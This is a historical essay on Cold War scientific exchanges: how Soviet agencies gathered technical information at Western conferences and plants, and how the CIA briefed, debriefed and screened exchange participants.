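In three days at a conference or an afternoon in a factory, a Soviet engineer could learn which of several approaches a Western team had chosen and whether it worked, which might spare his own institute from trying the others. He could also find out who was doing the work and how freely they talked about it, but he had no time to pick up know-how.

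According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet planners used such information to compare every major project, civilian or military, with the best Western technology before approving it. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Western material from all sources led the military industries to change their technical approach in about a hundred projects a year and to start several hundred new ones.

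In *The Titanium Gambit*, Sutter describes a dinner between Boeing and a Soviet delegation at a Paris restaurant in the late 1960s, when he was leading the design of the 747. The State Department had asked Boeing to meet the delegation, and the company agreed because it wanted to build a supersonic airliner out of titanium, a metal that Soviet engineers understood far better. The Americans asked their questions first, for at least an hour. The Soviet engineers then asked why Boeing hung its engines under the wings when most other manufacturers put them at the back of the fuselage. Sutter spent another hour explaining the effects on structural loads, drag, stalling and cabin space. He drew charts on the napkins and then on the tablecloth, and the Soviet engineers took the linen with them.

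Sutter told the Soviet engineers why Boeing placed its engines where it did. Any photograph of a Boeing jet would have shown them the placement itself. The first Soviet wide-bodied airliner, the Il-86, later appeared with four engines under its wings. The story depends on Sutter's memory, and the State Department had approved in advance the trade it describes.

A visit could also convince Soviet specialists of something they had already read. Guy Coriden, who worked for the intelligence agencies' committee on exchanges, the forerunner of COMEX, wrote in *The Intelligence Hand in East-West Exchange Visits* in 1958 that Soviet specialists covered the literature thoroughly and could have taken some Western methods from it. Apparently they had to see the methods in use before they accepted them.

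There is less evidence that Soviet visitors identified people to approach later. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984) quotes John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, as saying that Soviet intelligence services told scientists what to look for before they travelled to the West and expected them to assess Western colleagues as potential agents. McMahon was speaking of travelling scientists in general, and the article gives no case of a conversation at a meeting leading to a recruitment.

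### The conferences on the VPK's lists

In the late 1970s the VPK named at least 35 conferences around the world as possible sources of data for military research. Their subjects included radar, lasers, computers, microelectronics, missile engines, materials and marine technology. Because the VPK had chosen these meetings in advance, the Office of the Secretary of Defense concluded that Soviet agencies planned their collection there carefully. The Office ranked seven of the conferences by their significance to Soviet military projects and listed the use that Soviet evaluators reported for each.

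| Rank | Conference | Reported use | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | International Radar Conference | Better circuit designs for satellite radars and for aircraft over-the-horizon radars | GRU |
| 2 | Conference on Integrated Optics | Ways to make a new category of device for fibre-optic communications | KGB |
| 3 | Conference of the Aerospace and Electronic Systems Society of the IEEE, an engineers' association | Improvements to a radar that detects low-flying targets | KGB |
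| 4 | International Conference on Radar | Signal processing to overcome jamming and detect distant aircraft | GRU |
| 5 | International Conference on Nontraditional Energy Transformation Systems | Better-directed research on nuclear reactors in space | KGB |
| 6 | Conference on Millimetric and Submillimetric Equipment | Design of proximity fuzes | KGB |
| 7 | Symposium on Solar Energy Conversion | Cheaper and more efficient coatings for solar components on spacecraft | GRU |

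Most of these uses drew on information a competent listener could pick up in a few days, such as a better direction for research or a solution somebody else had tried. No item on the list is credited to the GKNT or the Academy of Sciences, although both were involved in scientific conferences. Intelligence officers may have attended the conferences themselves, or scientists may have reported to an intelligence service that then took the credit.

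The Pentagon also included documents from the International Radar Conference, the top-ranked meeting, in a separate list of GRU acquisitions. These may have been just the papers that every participant received, in which case the officer's main contribution was to get them to the right design bureau quickly.

The Soviets estimated that information from these conferences saved millions of rubles in long-range military research, or roughly 100 man-years of work. The first three meetings accounted for much of it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense does not show how that figure was calculated. The ministries' usual estimates of savings from skipped or shortened research probably consisted mainly of salaries and bonuses, and sometimes included the cost of unneeded tests.

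The conversion into man-years is puzzling. For two other ministries, the Pentagon equated savings of almost half a billion rubles with more than 100,000 man-years, or less than 5,000 rubles each. At that rate, 100 man-years would be worth less than half a million rubles, yet the conferences supposedly saved "millions". Salaries may have been only a small part of the conference savings, or the conversion rate may have been different.

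Any such estimate also required the evaluator to guess how long his engineers would have taken to find the same idea themselves, or to read it in the published papers once those reached Moscow. Since these were long-range projects, nobody could yet check the guess against a finished weapon. As with other VPK savings, the collectors stood to gain from a generous estimate, and a scientist who wanted to go abroad again had a similar reason to make his trip sound useful.

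Even if the figure is right, it is small by the standards of the Soviet programme. The Pentagon thought that documents on the American F-18 fighter had probably saved the Soviets over a thousand man-years of research, at least ten times as much as the conferences did.

Conferences admitted far more Soviet visitors than the formal exchanges could. In September 1981, *Parade* magazine, carried by The San Bernardino County Sun, reported that about 450 Soviet scientists and technicians had received visas since January 1980 to attend conferences or study technical subjects, compared with 77 who came under government-sponsored exchanges. By then, Washington was already keeping some Soviet scientists out of meetings. The article, a warning about lost technology, did not separate people who came for a three-day conference from those who stayed to study.

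### Adding a tour to a conference

A conference invitation could also get a Soviet scientist into laboratories that no exchange agreement had opened to him. Coriden described this as one of a series of tactics. Soviet negotiators first proposed exchanging delegations with only loose agreement on where each would go. They apparently hoped to plan their own tour after arriving, while using a full social calendar and careful guides to keep the Americans away from anything important in the Soviet Union. When American officials resisted, the Soviet side asked to attend conferences in the United States and then tried to arrange tours for the following days. In return, it offered Americans the same places that earlier visitors had seen.

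Because the request was split in two, private hosts made much of the decision. An American organiser might want Soviet scientists because they made his conference more attractive, and a professor or plant manager might enjoy showing a foreign guest around. These hosts had little reason to ask what an American would see in exchange. Coriden complained that hosts who had read in the newspapers about an open exchange policy made elaborate plans for Soviet visitors without considering reciprocity or the possibility that the government was already negotiating over visits in the same field. American intelligence officers did not simply want the invitations to stop, because they also valued conferences as a source of intelligence.

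The Soviet side next proposed stays of three to six months, but quietly dropped the idea when the Americans suggested fields of their own. By the time Coriden wrote, it had recently begun regularly accepting only part of an American proposal at the last minute, after long and friendly talks. American officials then had to accept less than they had asked for or abandon their preparations.

Coriden admitted that these tactics were less clear, and perhaps less deliberate, than he made them sound. He could only guess how Moscow made its decisions, and he thought Soviet security officials often frustrated colleagues who wanted technical knowledge. Visiting laboratories was also normal for scientists attending conferences abroad. Coriden was suspicious because the Soviet side changed its approach each time American demands for reciprocity got in the way.

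### Delegations in American factories

Soviet visitors could learn things in factories that they could not learn at conferences. Weiss (1996), in *Duping the Soviets*, wrote that Soviet science deserved its reputation but that Soviet managers had trouble turning laboratory results into products. Their plants were badly organised and had poor quality control. According to a CIA report quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Soviet aircraft designers had legally obtained plans of the C-5 Galaxy, a large American military transport, but needed information on manufacturing techniques even more. A manager touring a well-run American plant could at least see how its production lines were arranged and where work was inspected.

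Gus Weiss was an economic official on Nixon's National Security Council staff who later proposed feeding the KGB sabotaged technology. He says delegations of Soviet specialists began visiting US companies and laboratories in 1972 under the new bilateral agreements.

Some American companies also had their own agreements with the GKNT. *The Best Enemy Money Can Buy*, Sutton's polemic against Western trade with the Soviet Union, lists a protocol of 19 October 1973 between the GKNT and Control Data, which made some of the most powerful computers of the time. An American company could see such an agreement as a route to Soviet orders, but the GKNT also housed the Technical Center, which American intelligence described as the clearinghouse for collected technology.

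An agreement with a company did not guarantee that the GKNT would get the machines it wanted. Time reported that Soviet buyers spent three years trying to purchase a Cyber 76, a $13 million Control Data computer, before the US government blocked the sale. Knowledge was harder to stop, because a company that could not ship a computer might still be able to show visitors how it built one. The RAND report *Selling the Russians the Rope?* notes that critics of American export controls in the 1970s thought the controls focused too much on products and too little on skills and techniques.

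A completed sale could give Soviet engineers much better access than a tour. The Office of the Secretary of Defense describes "acceptance engineers", Soviet inspectors who usually spent a year or more at Western companies checking goods made for Soviet customers. Some were intelligence officers or had agreed to help them. Inspectors had time to learn how a process worked and get to know the staff. Companies in Western Europe and Japan seem to have been the main targets.

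Most of Weiss's stories about the American tours depend on his word. He says that about a third of a 100-member agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. That would have been more than 30 people, or over a tenth of Line X's worldwide strength a decade later. Some could have come from other services, but many may have been only suspected of being officers.

Weiss also tells of leading scientists and managers from the Soviet computer and electronics industry who obtained visas to visit the Uranus Liquid Crystal Watch Company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor company to their itinerary. Weiss believed they had timed the request so that the Defense Department could not object, though he acknowledged that it was legal. The request resembles the late changes Coriden complained about in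 1958, but Weiss cites no document for the story.

Oleson tells a related story in which a Soviet computer delegation toured Amdahl, a California computer manufacturer, and asked many technical questions. A few days after a caller alerted Weiss to the delegation, a university friend told him about the visit. The visit may have been part of the same trip. The story is not independent confirmation, because he took it from a magazine article whose writer, in Oleson's view, had used Weiss's unpublished memoir.

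In 1973, Weiss says, the Soviet government offered to buy 50 Lockheed airliners if the company, which was short of money, would build and equip a modern "aircraft city" in the Soviet Union. It made a similar offer to Boeing, and Weiss thought the aim was to extract technical data as the two companies competed. The *Parade* article does not mention Lockheed but partly supports Weiss's account of Boeing. It says Americans let 20 Soviet visitors tour a Boeing plant because they believed Moscow wanted to buy large numbers of jumbo jets.

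*Parade* also has an early version of the best-known story about these tours, in which visitors to Boeing collected metal on their shoes. The published accounts agree on the trick but on little else:

- *Parade* said in 1981 that the visitors wore special shoes that picked up shavings of secret alloys. It named George Keegan, a former head of Air Force Intelligence, as its source for other details of the tour, including thousands of photographs and access to secret laboratories. It gave no source for the shoes.
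- The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* said in 1988 that Soviet officials had used adhesive soles at American "aircraft plants", and credited an unnamed Soviet defector.
- Weiss wrote in 1996 that one guest at Boeing had put adhesive on his shoes. He named no source.

The three accounts may all go back to one person. The story appeared in print only weeks after Mitterrand told Reagan about Vetrov, so it probably did not come from Vetrov's documents. The defector would be the best witness if he had first-hand knowledge, but the newspaper does not say how he knew. The trick is plausible. An American official said in the same article that the Soviets brushed over the ground at a chemical weapons depot before foreign inspectors came, so that the inspectors could not take samples. But metal from a factory floor would mainly have shown a metallurgist what was in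 an alloy, and much less about how to make large, reliable aircraft parts.

Weiss admitted that officials dismissed his warnings in the early 1970s because he had only "anecdotal clues", not direct evidence, of an organised Soviet effort. Vetrov's papers, which he read in 1981, confirmed that Line X was collecting on a huge scale. Weiss felt that they confirmed his worst fears, but he does not say that they mentioned Boeing, the watch company or the agricultural delegation.

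It is also unclear how much the Boeing visit helped Soviet aviation. *Parade* complained that the Soviet Union built its own wide-bodied Ilyushins instead of buying American aircraft. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* said that the Il-86 looked American and that its designers had developed it unusually quickly. Sutter, who knew the American original well, remembered the Il-86 as a poor aeroplane that took a very long time to develop and was built in small numbers.

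## How the United States collected intelligence through exchanges

American intelligence officers mostly waited for their scientists to come home and then asked what they had seen. Soviet planners could send a scientist to an American laboratory with a list of questions, but the Americans had much less control over their own scientists. The CIA's Contact Division did the questioning. It had field offices across the United States and relied on people who gave information voluntarily. In *Techniques of Domestic Intelligence Collection*, an article on the division's methods in the agency's in-house journal, Czajkowski (1959) reported that more than 40,000 individuals and companies had helped the division since 1948. That total covers every subject and country, and exchange scientists can only have been a small part of it.

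The division was collecting intelligence from visits before there was a formal programme. When the White House asked for intelligence on the Soviet farm delegation of 1955, the division supplied it. The information may well have come from the delegation's American hosts, since Czajkowski says CIA policy forbade interviewing temporary foreign visitors.

### The invitations of 1955–56

Around the same time, several American scientists who were already Contact Division sources received private invitations to the Soviet Union. The division's chief, whom the CIA history calls Mr Ashcraft, saw a unique chance to learn about the agency's priority target.

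The scientists worried that they might have to explain a trip to Moscow the next time their security clearances were reviewed. Senator Joseph McCarthy's campaign against supposed communists was recent, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had lost his clearance in 1954, partly because of his past associations. Ashcraft therefore asked the government for a policy statement approving such visits, so that the scientists could return without stigma.

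The request also suited the division, because it could not debrief scientists who were too afraid to go. Eisenhower's approval of NSC 5607 in June 1956 gave exchanges the official backing that the scientists had lacked, but it is unclear whether Ashcraft's memorandum influenced that decision.

### Briefing and debriefing a traveller

Czajkowski describes the procedure for a company official going abroad, which was probably similar for a scientist. The contact officer found likely sources through trade journals, directories, other agencies and people he already knew. Exchange travellers were presumably easier to find, because the intelligence agencies' committee on exchanges had its secretariat inside the Contact Division.

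The officer always began with the head of the company or institution, who then named the person with the information. He showed his CIA credentials and stressed that he did not represent the FBI. He promised never to connect the source's name with the information or pass the information to an agency that might use it to regulate or punish anyone. In return, he asked the source to keep the contact secret. The first conversation required no security clearance, but if the officer wanted to continue, he asked headquarters to clear the source.

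The officer then had to decide whether to brief the traveller by telling him before he left what the intelligence agencies wanted to know. According to Czajkowski, officers seldom did this. Some travellers were outraged at the idea of being recruited as spies, and others could not resist telling people abroad that they were after inside information for the CIA. If the officer trusted a traveller, he collected questions for him from all the intelligence agencies. Otherwise he might say only that whatever interested the traveller as a specialist would also interest the government.

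After the trip, the officer arranged a debriefing as soon as the traveller had time. He used the questions from the briefing, or obtained a new set if there had been no briefing, and also asked for as much detail as possible on anything else of interest. A copy of the traveller's trip report could shorten the interview. Some travellers preferred to take away an outline of the questions and dictate their answers into a tape recorder. The officer also tried to get maps, flow charts, photographs and floor plans. If a traveller would not give up his only copy, the officer asked to borrow it for 30 days so that it could be copied in Washington. He then wrote a short report, which circulated only among the intelligence agencies.

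In *The Collection of Scientific Intelligence from Overt Sources Aboard*, a message to the State Department about scientific attachés, the CIA said it would prefer, where appropriate, to have the Contact Division brief outgoing scientists and engineers and debrief them on their return.

Debriefing American scientists only after they returned, without giving them questions beforehand, was safer for them than Soviet tasking was for Soviet scientists visiting the United States, because they had no mission to reveal if the KGB questioned them. But it produced worse intelligence. A chemist who did not know that analysts were arguing about a particular process had no reason to look closely at it, and by the time he got home it was too late to do so.

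Soviet visitors to the United States were also a source, but officers could not approach them directly, so they enlisted an intermediary at the host firm or university. They told him what the agencies wanted to know and encouraged him to work their questions into his conversations with the guest. He could also assess the visitor's competence and personality. Czajkowski considered this less satisfactory than a direct interview, but better than giving the impression that the United States invited people only to exploit them. An American professor who agreed was doing much the same as a co-opted Soviet scientist, but in his own laboratory, and he could refuse without losing his right to travel.

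Interpreters could also pick up information. Coriden writes that a Soviet scientist told "a friendly US interpreter" that he had been summoned to Moscow, had arrived without even a toothbrush, and had learned that he was leaving the next morning for three weeks in the United States. The CIA journal once described a contributor, Francis Agnor, as a linguist who had interpreted for exchange delegations, but that does not prove that he was collecting intelligence at the time.

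The best public statement of what this collection produced comes from six members of the Corson panel with high security clearances, who met intelligence officials twice in 1982. Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982) wrote in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* that American exchange participants had provided "significant intelligence reporting" on Soviet military technology. The published version gives no example, and the officials who supplied the information also ran the collection. But the group probably did not just repeat what those officials said, because it was sceptical of them on other points, such as their habit of treating long hours in a library as suspicious. It also found that American scientists often filed trip reports late, and sometimes not at all, even when a government contract required them.

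### Choosing where Americans would go

Travellers could report in debriefings only what they had been allowed to see, so the intelligence agencies also tried to influence where they went. Their committee brought together the CIA, the State Department, the armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission and the FBI. Besides its defensive work on Soviet visits, the committee told the State Department which proposed American trips could yield intelligence, and it suggested new exchanges. It began suggesting topics because the government had approved so few that Soviet proposals were determining what the exchanges covered.

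Reciprocity gave the committee bargaining power because the State Department could demand access to a Soviet installation that no American had visited in return for allowing a Soviet tour. Coriden wrote in 1958 that this had opened some previously unvisited installations, though he named none. He also thought refusals were useful because they showed which areas the Soviet authorities were sensitive about.

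Refusals are hard to interpret, however. Soviet officials might close a factory to visitors because it made missile parts, because it stood beside a military airfield, or because they were ashamed of how old it was. They might also disagree among themselves. Coriden acknowledged that some Soviet projects had collapsed after "frenzied effort" for reasons nobody on the American side knew. Analysts could therefore use a refusal to decide where to look with other sources, but they could not infer from it what they would find.

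The British and Canadian programmes suggest that this bargaining made a difference. Coriden compared them with the American one in passages that censors removed from the first release of his article but that appear in the fuller CIA release (2020). The British had money and a strong central committee, but did not negotiate itineraries to test sensitive points in Soviet technology. They obtained valuable exchanges only where Soviet and British interests happened to coincide. The Canadian government obtained some good intelligence by guiding private citizens, but failed to arrange an exchange in any of its priority fields. When its terms became too demanding, Soviet officials went to private Canadians instead.

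The State Department had no government money to guarantee that a negotiated exchange would take place, and it depended on private hosts and travellers whose aims often differed from those of the intelligence agencies.

### What the Soviet authorities held back

The Soviet government had kept most of its territory closed to foreigners since 1937, and it tightly restricted travel in the rest. Byrnes reports in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* that American exchange scholars often could not make short trips essential to their research. Scientists also had trouble getting into laboratories. In the first year of the university exchange, the United States let a Soviet scholar do high-energy physics at the University of California's Livermore laboratories. The following year, Moscow refused a visa to a young Livermore scholar who wanted to work in the same field in the Soviet Union.

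Soviet hosts decided whom American visitors could meet. Wylie complained that visitors saw only the installations and scientists the state had chosen. Few visitors knew Russian, so most depended on a guide or interpreter. They could judge the equipment they were shown, but could not tell whether another institute had anything better.

Soviet scientists also faced controls. Those who answered foreign invitations without permission suffered for it, according to Coriden, and the government repeatedly warned citizens against talking freely to Western visitors. Delegations going abroad brought their own interpreters. Coriden took this as a sign that Moscow was worried about how much information was getting out.

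Soviet law backed these warnings with criminal penalties. Wylie wrote that a military court could try a civilian scientist for disclosing state secrets, a crime ordinarily punishable by death and the loss of all property. Under a 1947 law, a serviceman who revealed specially guarded military information, even through negligence, faced ten to twenty years in a labour camp. An accompanying decree defined such information to include most facts about the war industries and the country's physical and economic reserves.

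Wylie also pointed to the doctrine of analogy, which let courts punish acts that no law specifically prohibited if they resembled a crime. His account came from a 1955 book and was out of date, because the Soviet Union had abolished the doctrine in a 1958 legal reform. Soviet scientists still had good reason to say less than they knew, since they could not be sure what an official would later decide was secret.

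These controls protected Soviet secrets, but they also hindered Soviet collection. When a Soviet ministry wanted its engineers inside an advanced American plant, the security services could refuse to open the site that Washington asked for in return. Coriden noticed that negotiations over a single itinerary could last six months. He took this as a sign that technical gain and internal security conflicted more in the Soviet Union than in any Western country, and he concluded that security prevailed. Moscow would not let Americans visit "trouble spots" even to get something it badly wanted, and it often lost its own visit as a result.

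This was partly guesswork, and Coriden was assessing a programme he helped to run. He thought the American system had slightly more advantages than the Soviet one, which is not what most of his colleagues said in later years. In 1962, Wylie treated many of the same controls as proof that the United States was losing. The two men differed partly because Coriden measured Soviet gains against what Moscow wanted, while Wylie compared them with what Americans learned.

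Security was also uneven. An anonymous American who knew Russian and visited the Soviet Union as a tourist wrote an article for the same issue of the CIA journal in which Coriden's appeared. Soviet officials guarded installations carefully, but he found much less care in places where nobody expected a foreigner:

- He befriended a young woman in a second-hand bookshop in Moscow and bought a classified five-volume military history that had apparently come in with an officer's old books.
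- He bought another classified history in a Leningrad military bookshop after showing the empty holder for a Soviet officer's identity card.
- He asked to see material in a library of the Academy of Sciences and obtained unpublished dissertations without giving his name.
- He photographed scale models of aircraft at an aviation institute, including a prototype that he said American intelligence had never seen before.

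The tourist recommended these methods partly because he considered them legal, but they were not necessarily legal for the people who helped him. Under the law Wylie described, an officer who carelessly let a classified book reach a shop could have gone to a labour camp.

### Atomic energy

Atomic energy was the only scientific field in which American intelligence officials claimed a clear advantage, and contacts in that field began before the formal exchanges. In August 1955, a few weeks after the Geneva summit, the United Nations held a conference there on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. More than 1,400 delegates from 73 countries came. The United States brought a small working reactor, and Soviet scientists described the nuclear power station they had started at Obninsk the year before.

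Before the Geneva conference, American physicists had met hardly any of the people running the Soviet nuclear programme. At Geneva they could read Soviet papers containing technical data and question the scientists who wrote them. A delegate could learn who was in charge of a subject, how well he understood it and which questions he evaded. However, both governments had decided in advance what they could safely disclose, and the Soviet papers dealt with power stations and research rather than bombs.

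Regular visits followed. In November 1959 John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and his Soviet counterpart, Vasily Emelyanov, agreed on a programme of matched exchanges. By 1962, the interagency committee had concluded in its annual evaluation that the Soviet Union might have made a slight net gain from scientific exchanges in general, but that the United States had gained more from the atomic energy exchanges. McGrath, who reported this, said the atomic exchanges had been "carefully negotiated".

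He gave no further explanation, but the structure of the programme probably helped. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the main American nuclear laboratories, so it could refuse Soviet visits to them unless Americans could visit Soviet sites in return. The National Academy of Sciences had no laboratories to bargain with. The Soviet nuclear programme had also been so secret that an American might learn a lot from an ordinary reactor tour, whereas Soviet physicists could already read much about American reactors in print.

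The official judgement is weaker than it sounds, partly because the committee that made it was responsible for getting intelligence out of the exchanges. The Atomic Energy Commission also had a seat on that committee. McGrath did not describe any discovery made on a visit. Wylie, who had seen some of these evaluations, wrote that those claiming an American gain from a particular exchange gave no specific evidence for it.

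Soviet behaviour provides a little independent support. For the 1964–65 academic year, the Soviet ministry nominated six nuclear researchers through the university exchange, although their proper route was the atomic energy programme. The Soviet government let the atomic programme lapse the following year. Byrnes thought it was trying to get its people in by another route. Moscow might have acted this way because it had come to see the matched visits as a bad bargain, but relations were also worsening because of Vietnam.

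### Penkovsky

Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel in the GRU, volunteered the most valuable intelligence to come through scientific contacts. His cover job was with the state committee that coordinated scientific research, a forerunner of the GKNT, where he looked after foreign delegations and helped arrange Soviet visits abroad. The GRU wanted an officer there to meet Western engineers and businessmen who might be useful, but the post also gave Penkovsky an official reason to meet Westerners when he decided to change sides.

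In August 1960 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, stopped two American students in Moscow and asked them to take a letter to their embassy. The CIA was slow to find a safe way to answer, and Penkovsky then turned to the delegations that passed through his office. Greville Wynne, a British businessman who had brought a group of industrial specialists to Moscow, became his link to British intelligence. In April 1961 Penkovsky travelled to London with a Soviet delegation. He accompanied its members during the day and met British and American intelligence officers in a hotel at night. They met again in London and Paris that year.

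In Moscow, Penkovsky photographed secret documents and passed on thousands of pages. His material included manuals for Soviet missiles, which helped American analysts understand the weapons they found in Cuba in October 1962. The KGB arrested him that month. In May 1963, a Soviet court tried him and Wynne, and sentenced Penkovsky to death and Wynne to prison.

Penkovsky's case is weak evidence of what an ordinary exchange could produce, because most of the visits he used were commercial and British, and he gave away secrets that no visiting scientist would have been shown. It does show a risk in the Soviet practice of placing intelligence officers in scientific organisations. These officers had to meet foreigners and travel to do their jobs, so the security services could not watch them as closely as they watched a physicist at a closed institute. Penkovsky had passed the vetting meant to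 stop unreliable people from going abroad.

### Refusals, and scholars under suspicion

Some American scientists did not want to help. On 24 January 1962, a CIA officer visited Patrick Wall, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and asked what direction certain foreign scientists were taking in their neurophysiology research. Wall explained why he felt he should not answer, and the officer left. In a letter to *Science* describing the meeting, Wall wrote that he would have answered the same questions "without hesitation" if a colleague had asked them.

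The information was the sort that scientists exchange at any conference, so Wall was objecting to who was asking for it rather than protecting a secret. The part of the letter that Wylie quotes does not include Wall's reasons, but a scientist in his position could reasonably have worried that foreign colleagues would stop speaking freely if they thought their remarks might end up in a CIA report. Wylie used the letter as evidence of an American disadvantage. He accepted that American officers should have no power to compel answers in peacetime, but pointed out that Soviet officers had that power.

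The danger was greater for people who returned to the Soviet Union. On 31 October 1963, the KGB arrested Frederick Barghoorn, a Yale political scientist finishing a research trip as a tourist, outside his Moscow hotel after a stranger pushed papers into his hands. Two days earlier, the FBI had arrested a Soviet trade employee, Igor Ivanov, for espionage, and the KGB probably wanted an American to exchange for him. The United States postponed talks on renewing the exchange agreement, and President Kennedy said publicly that Barghoorn was not on an intelligence mission. The Soviet government released him on 16 November.

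The KGB did not need a real American spy to make such an arrest, so it would be wrong to blame the CIA for this one. But American intelligence had made accusations against scholars easier to believe. In the late 1950s, the CIA persuaded young Americans, some of them students, to travel to the Soviet Union as tourists, take photographs and discreetly collect information. Soviet police caught several of them, and exchange students who had nothing to do with the scheme also came under suspicion.

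The CIA also created sham foundations, including the Northcraft Educational Fund and the J. N. Kaplan Fund, which gave "students" money to travel as tourists. In 1962 the agency set up a programme to help young scholars meet Soviet students. Two senior American specialists on the Soviet Union sat on the programme's board without knowing that the CIA was behind it, and the professional association for Slavic studies published its advertisements. American newspapers exposed some of the agency's secret university funding in 1967, so Soviet officials who suspected an exchange scholar of having hidden sponsors could now point to real examples.

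Byrnes, who had helped to administer the university exchange, wrote that neither he nor his colleagues knew of any participant who had spied. He had an interest in saying so, but he also reported that the committee had once sent a young man who concealed that he had worked for an intelligence organisation for several years. *Pravda* later accused the man of travelling for the CIA. Byrnes knew of no evidence that the man had done anything improper on the trip, and the Soviet authorities let him return several times.

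### The rules on using participants

The Inter-University Committee tried to keep intelligence out of its programme from the start. It made each participant promise to do nothing but full-time study, and threatened to recall anyone who engaged in intelligence work. In 1956 a new CIA employee on the West Coast asked one of the committee's first travellers to look out for useful information. The traveller refused and told the committee's chairman, who sent a senior scholar to see Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. Dulles agreed that the agency would not use scholars in the programme under any circumstances.

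Byrnes thought that the CIA accepted this mainly because it had little to lose. A historian living in a Soviet dormitory would learn few secrets, the KGB would quickly notice an amateur spy, and many students would publicise any approach from the agency. The United States also needed more people who understood the Soviet Union. But the promise the agency renewed in 1960 covered only graduate students, young scholars and language teachers on a summer programme. The CIA refused to rule out contacting senior scholars, though Byrnes had no evidence that it gave any of them an assignment.

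The promise was not fully kept either. Every year until 1965, an applicant reported an enquiry from a CIA employee. Byrnes blamed over-eager officers far from Washington who had not heard of the agreement, and said the agency reprimanded them. Officers also interviewed some participants after they returned, though apparently not often. Some agreed to talk, but others refused because they wanted to protect their Soviet friends and be able to go back with a clear conscience.

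A later set of internal rules shows where the CIA drew the line. CIA's *DDO Instruction No. 50-10* (1973) restricted what it called the "operational use" of certain groups, which included recruiting people or getting them to provide information at the agency's request, whether or not they knew whom they were helping. It banned this for some groups and required high-level approval for others:

| Group or activity | Rule in September 1973 |
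|---|---|
| Members and trainees of ACTION, the federal volunteer agency that included the Peace Corps | No operational use; a five-year wait for most former members |
| Teachers, researchers and students with grants from a board appointed by the President | No operational use while they held the grant |
| Most other participants in certain programmes whose names are blacked out | Allowed only with approval from the head of the operations directorate |
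| Members of the academic community | Allowed selectively, with approval from the head of an area division |
| Ordinary briefing and debriefing by the Contact Division's successor | No approval from the head of operations, if it covered only what a person learned in his normal activities |

Under these rules, a contact officer could ask a metallurgist what he had seen at an institute in Kiev, but needed approval before asking him to go there. The distinction was less clear for official exchanges, because the intelligence agencies helped choose topics and destinations. A scientist might follow his normal programme and answer questions afterwards without knowing that an intelligence committee had wanted someone to go where he went.

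The ban on using grant holders was also narrow. The Church Committee, which investigated American intelligence for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, found that the ban protected only teachers, scholars and students with grants from the Board of Foreign Scholarships. According to the passage reproduced in *American academic community and CIA*, the CIA could still use artists, athletes and other specialists supported under the same law, as well as participants in any other government-funded exchange. The senators were disturbed that the agency seemed to be holding back mainly from fear of exposure rather than concern for the people and universities involved.

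Censors removed the names of several programmes from the 1973 instruction, so it is uncertain whether the strictest rules covered young scholars going to the Soviet Union in the 1970s. At the agencies' request, the committee's report also omits its chapters on espionage and on cover, the false identities and jobs that intelligence officers use. Cases involving exchange participants would most likely have appeared in those chapters.

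The committee recommended a law against the operational use of academics on government-funded programmes. A 1980 statement in The Harvard Crimson's *The CIA and Academic Freedom* criticised the CIA for still not giving academics the guarantee against covert use that it had given clergy and journalists.

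## How the United States screened Soviet visits

The intelligence committee that suggested where American scientists should go also advised the State Department on which Soviet scientists to admit. The State Department made the final decision, and it sometimes accepted a visit to serve another American aim even when the committee expected the United States to lose more than it gained.

### From nomination to arrival

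In the mid-1960s, if the Soviet Ministry of Higher Education nominated an engineer to spend a year working on solid-state electronics at an American university, the nomination went to the Soviet and East European Exchanges Staff, the State Department office that ran the programme. Until 1966, according to the CIA history, this office met every two weeks with the department's Soviet desk and cultural bureau, the Defense and Commerce departments, the Atomic Energy Commission, the US Information Agency, the CIA and the National Academy of Sciences.

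The CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence and Office of Research and Reports assessed the proposal. The interagency committee then combined their views with those of other intelligence agencies, and often the Commerce Department, in a single estimate for the State Department, as McGrath describes. This estimate, the intelligence opinion, weighed the intelligence the United States might gain from the exchange against the intelligence and technology it might lose.

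The State Department also received a much narrower military security opinion on whether the engineer would come into contact with work under a Defense Department contract at his host university or elsewhere on his itinerary. The committee's secretariat forwarded this opinion from the armed services. The CIA history dates the arrangement to 1963, but a draft directive in the CIA's *Coordination and Exploitation of East-West Exchange Program* (1962) already made the agency responsible for giving the State Department the Defense Department's views on security.

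Under the military's approach, officials could look up whether a host had defence contracts, but contracts were only a rough guide to what a visitor might learn. A chemist could be doing harmless basic research with Navy money, and a company making the best computers in the world could have no defence contracts. The problem grew over time. The CIA's *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981) warned that commercial interests were replacing government programmes as the main driver of American research, which left more advanced technology outside the defence security system.

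The State Department weighed both opinions against its policy and propaganda aims. McGrath says it largely followed the intelligence agencies' technical advice. If it approved the engineer, the universities' committee found him a place. Byrnes reports in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* that the State Department sometimes asked the committee to keep a visitor away from a university department doing important classified research, and that the committee sometimes moved him to an equally good one elsewhere. The universities sometimes persuaded the State Department to admit a scholar when they found the Defense Department's reasons for a refusal unconvincing.

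Once the engineer arrived, the FBI was responsible for counter-intelligence. It reported to the State Department through its own channel, and it is unclear how closely it worked with the committee. The CIA history lists the FBI among the committee's early members, but a 1958 membership list omits it, and according to a 1974 report, it took no part in the work of the committee's immediate predecessor. The FBI ended its surveillance of Soviet scholars on campuses in August 1958 after the universities objected. From then on, the chairman of the universities' committee talked to security officers only about particular incidents, including two or three in which the FBI had evidence that a Soviet participant was not a genuine scholar.

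### Weighing gain against loss

The Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Third Semi-Annual Report of IAC Ad Hoc Committee on Exchanges* (1958) best shows how the intelligence opinion worked, because it applied the formula to the first twelve official exchanges. The committee thought the United States had come out ahead, or probably had, in four (automation, epidemiology, mass feeding and radio engineering). It gave the advantage to the other side in five, three with Poland (housing, steel and coal) and two with the Soviet Union (the 1955 farm exchange and one on peat and taconite, a low-grade iron ore). It called the Soviet housing and public health exchanges about even, and it did not yet have all the reports on metallurgy.

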